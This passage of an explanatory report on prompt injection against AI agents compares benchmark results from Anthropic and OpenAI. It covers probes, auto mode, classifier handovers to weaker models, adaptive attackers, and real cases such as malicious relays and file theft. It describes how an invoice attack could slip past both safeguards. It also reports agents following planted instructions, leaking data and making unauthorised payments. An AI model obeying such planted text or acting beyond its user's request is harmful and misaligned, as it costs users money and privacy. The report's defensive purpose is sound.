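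A firm therefore can't estimate its own risk from the average. If the bookkeeper's work resembles the weak scenario, the relevant figure is 7.5 percent. The sample of scenarios is also small. With one of 14 broken, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a third.

Uneven difficulty lowers the chance of success over many attempts, but an attacker who learns can raise it. The formula gives attempt 200 the same chance of success as attempt 1, although someone who has studied 199 failures may have found a much better attack.

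Attacking many victims once each also differs from attacking one victim many times. Anthropic writes that a malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes would compromise every agent that summarises it, but its published rates imply far fewer victims. If the email were as effective as the benchmark's attacks, the July rates for a single attempt imply about 2 successes against Opus 5 and 31 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual number could be far from either figure, because copies of one email sent to the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

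### Attacks on the screen and in the browser

In its later card, Anthropic repeats the computer-use test with newer models and measures the effect of injection probes. These probes inspect tool output before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Model | No probes, attempts | No probes, scenarios | Probes, attempts | Probes, scenarios |
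|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 4 of 14 | 3.29% | 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 7 of 14 | 1.04% | 4 of 14 |
| Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 1.93% | 5 of 14 |

The third row corrects the rate published in July for Opus 5 without thinking, which was 0.39 percent. Gray Swan later found that a default setting had left thinking on in those runs. The corrected rate is nine times as high. A developer who had switched thinking off to save money, because the first figure made it look unimportant, would have accepted much more risk than they realised.

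Probes made little difference to Opus 5 in the computer-use test, but in the coding test they cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 2.68 to 0.39 percent. Their benefit in one kind of environment therefore doesn't reliably predict their benefit in another.

The browser test measures a stronger set of safeguards. Its attacks reach the model through screenshots or the page's text, and a program checks whether each one worked. Anthropic compared the model without safeguards to the model in "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the July version, with thinking on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.08 percent with auto mode (one in 1,290). In the later version, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64 percent of attempts without safeguards and in none of 1,100 attempts with auto mode.

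These are very good results, but the tests didn't include an attacker who knows about auto mode. The attacks in the later version came from tests against Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them after auto mode blocked them. Anthropic expects the two layers to fail independently, because one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. But the false invoice could get past both for related reasons. It contains no instruction for a probe to flag, and the transfer it leads to is the kind of action the bookkeeper requested.

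### When one safeguard weakens another

Fable 5.1 has classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of them blocks a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. These classifiers are mainly meant to stop hostile users, but they also change which model an outsider's attack reaches.

In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded in 9.77 percent of the requests Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall attack success rate was 9.26 percent for Fable 5.1 and 0.3 percent for Sonnet 5, an otherwise less capable model that never handed a request to another model.

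The pattern was similar in the browser. About 16 percent of attempts led to a handover to the older model, but these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12 percent of the time after a handover and 1 percent of the time otherwise. The two groups may have contained different attacks, so the older model may not explain the whole difference. On the Gray Swan benchmark, handovers made no difference to Fable 5.1's attack success rate. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

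A threat model may therefore have to cover more than one model. If an outsider's text can influence which model responds, the security of the weakest one matters too.

### Why fixed attacks are not enough

A fixed set of attacks tests how a model handles attacks that are already known. Developers can train against them, so a model may score well and still be vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued against relying on such sets in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which showed that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defender has to commit to a defence first, and the attacker can then study it.

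Fixed test sets also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason.

The later Anthropic card shows how much test results depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The table gives results with thinking on and no probes.

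| Model | First Shade, attempts | First Shade, scenarios | Stronger Shade, attempts | Stronger Shade, scenarios |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 failed in about one in 37 attempts by the first attacker and nine in ten by the second, stronger attacker. It looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but much less safe against the second. Probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate on Opus 5 to 18.21 percent of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

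Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more permissive than real threats because it trained on the test scenarios. That is fair, and the 90.93 percent figure is not the chance that a programmer's agent will fall for an attack on a web page. But the first attacker trained on the same scenarios, so its low success rate mostly reflected its weaker skill.

Gray Swan built the stronger attacker for coding, so Fable 5.1's 0.07 percent result for computer use was not measured against a comparable one. The result might hold up, but the coding results are a good reason to check before relying on it.

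### GPT-Red and an outside check

OpenAI trains and tests its models with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. During training, GPT-Red searches for attacks that work, and the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI reports that in GPT-Red's tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra. The share that succeeded fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18.

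A model trained against GPT-Red should do well in GPT-Red's tests. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI kept some attackers out of the training, which better shows whether resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. It doesn't describe doing this for the injection tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a useful outside check, the improvement was smaller but still large. The attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra.

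OpenAI also built a test around a message board that an agent finds while browsing. The board contains instructions to reveal private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. The developers revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed its instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. The board was simulated and the agents had no internet connection, so the test measures how agents respond to planted text but doesn't cover how an outsider would get it in front of them.

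### Hostile users and ordinary accidents

Developers test for hostile users separately. Anthropic gives its models 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as collecting information on private individuals, and counts how many they refuse. With no added safeguards, Opus 5 refused 93.75 percent and Mythos 5.1 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.1) refused 85.71 percent.

A model can improve against one of these attackers and get worse against the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But in tests of coding and computer use without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A buyer worried about shared computers could therefore reasonably choose a different model from one worried about hostile web pages.

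OpenAI also tests for harm that occurs without an attacker. Its agents work in realistic email, messaging and sales programs, where instructions are ambiguous, items look alike and permissions are complicated. Every task has a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8 percent of cases and Astra in 3.4 percent. The product's default written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation lowered these rates to 8.0 and 3.0 percent.

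The policy helped most with payments. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent and Astra's from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. Astra's rate of data leaks barely changed, at 4.3 percent without the policy and 4.5 percent with it. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates are higher than a typical user should expect. Even so, the bookkeeper's firm could lose money to a mistaken payment as easily as to a fraudulent one, and no defence against planted instructions would prevent the mistake.

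All these results are for models from mid-2026 or slightly later. Anthropic has since released another version of its most capable model, announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Attacks outside the tests

The injection results in these cards come from tests. They do not count real attacks on customers, although probes running in live products could help produce such a count. Anthropic used to publish results from a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked its newest model directly for rewards, but it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. A bounty would involve more realistic attackers, though the company would still have invited them.

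The malicious relays that Liu, Shou and colleagues found were the work of real attackers. The table lists this case alongside three demonstrations on real products, all described earlier.

| Case | Who carried it out | What the attacker controlled | Role of screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious relays | Relay operators | Messages between agent and model | None needed |
| Phishing page for the Comet browser | Guardio, a security company | A web page, refined using the agent's leaked reasoning | Comet took them, but the feedback was text |
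| File theft through Claude Cowork | Demonstrated in an outside report to Anthropic | A file in the user's folder | None needed |
| Malicious prompt for Claude Code | Anthropic's own researcher | The instruction that an employee pasted in | None |

The relay operators are attackers inside the pipeline, while the developers' injection tests simulate an outsider. Resisting every attack in those tests would therefore not protect an agent against the relay operators.

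Guardio's demonstration is closest to the permissive attacker in Anthropic's tests. Guardio got feedback from the target and could revise its page before showing it to a victim, which supports the view that real attackers can rehearse their attacks.

The Cowork case required a malicious file in the user's folder, but the attacker did not need to watch the agent or know the model's weights. The employee who pasted in the malicious prompt was honest, but the prompt came from an attacker, so this kind of attack fits neither a test of planted web content nor a test of hostile users.

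Three of the four cases worked through text that the agent or its software handled directly. None of the four depended on a subtly altered image, a window that moved before a click or a backdoor in the model. Attackers have little reason to learn to manipulate images or timing while text in a file is enough.

Four cases cannot show how common such attacks are, and successful ones may be hard to recognise. If the bookkeeper's agent paid the false invoice, the bank would record an ordinary transfer from the firm's own session. The firm might not discover the loss until Alder Print asked to be paid, and would then need the agent's saved history to tell whether the agent or the bookkeeper had been deceived.
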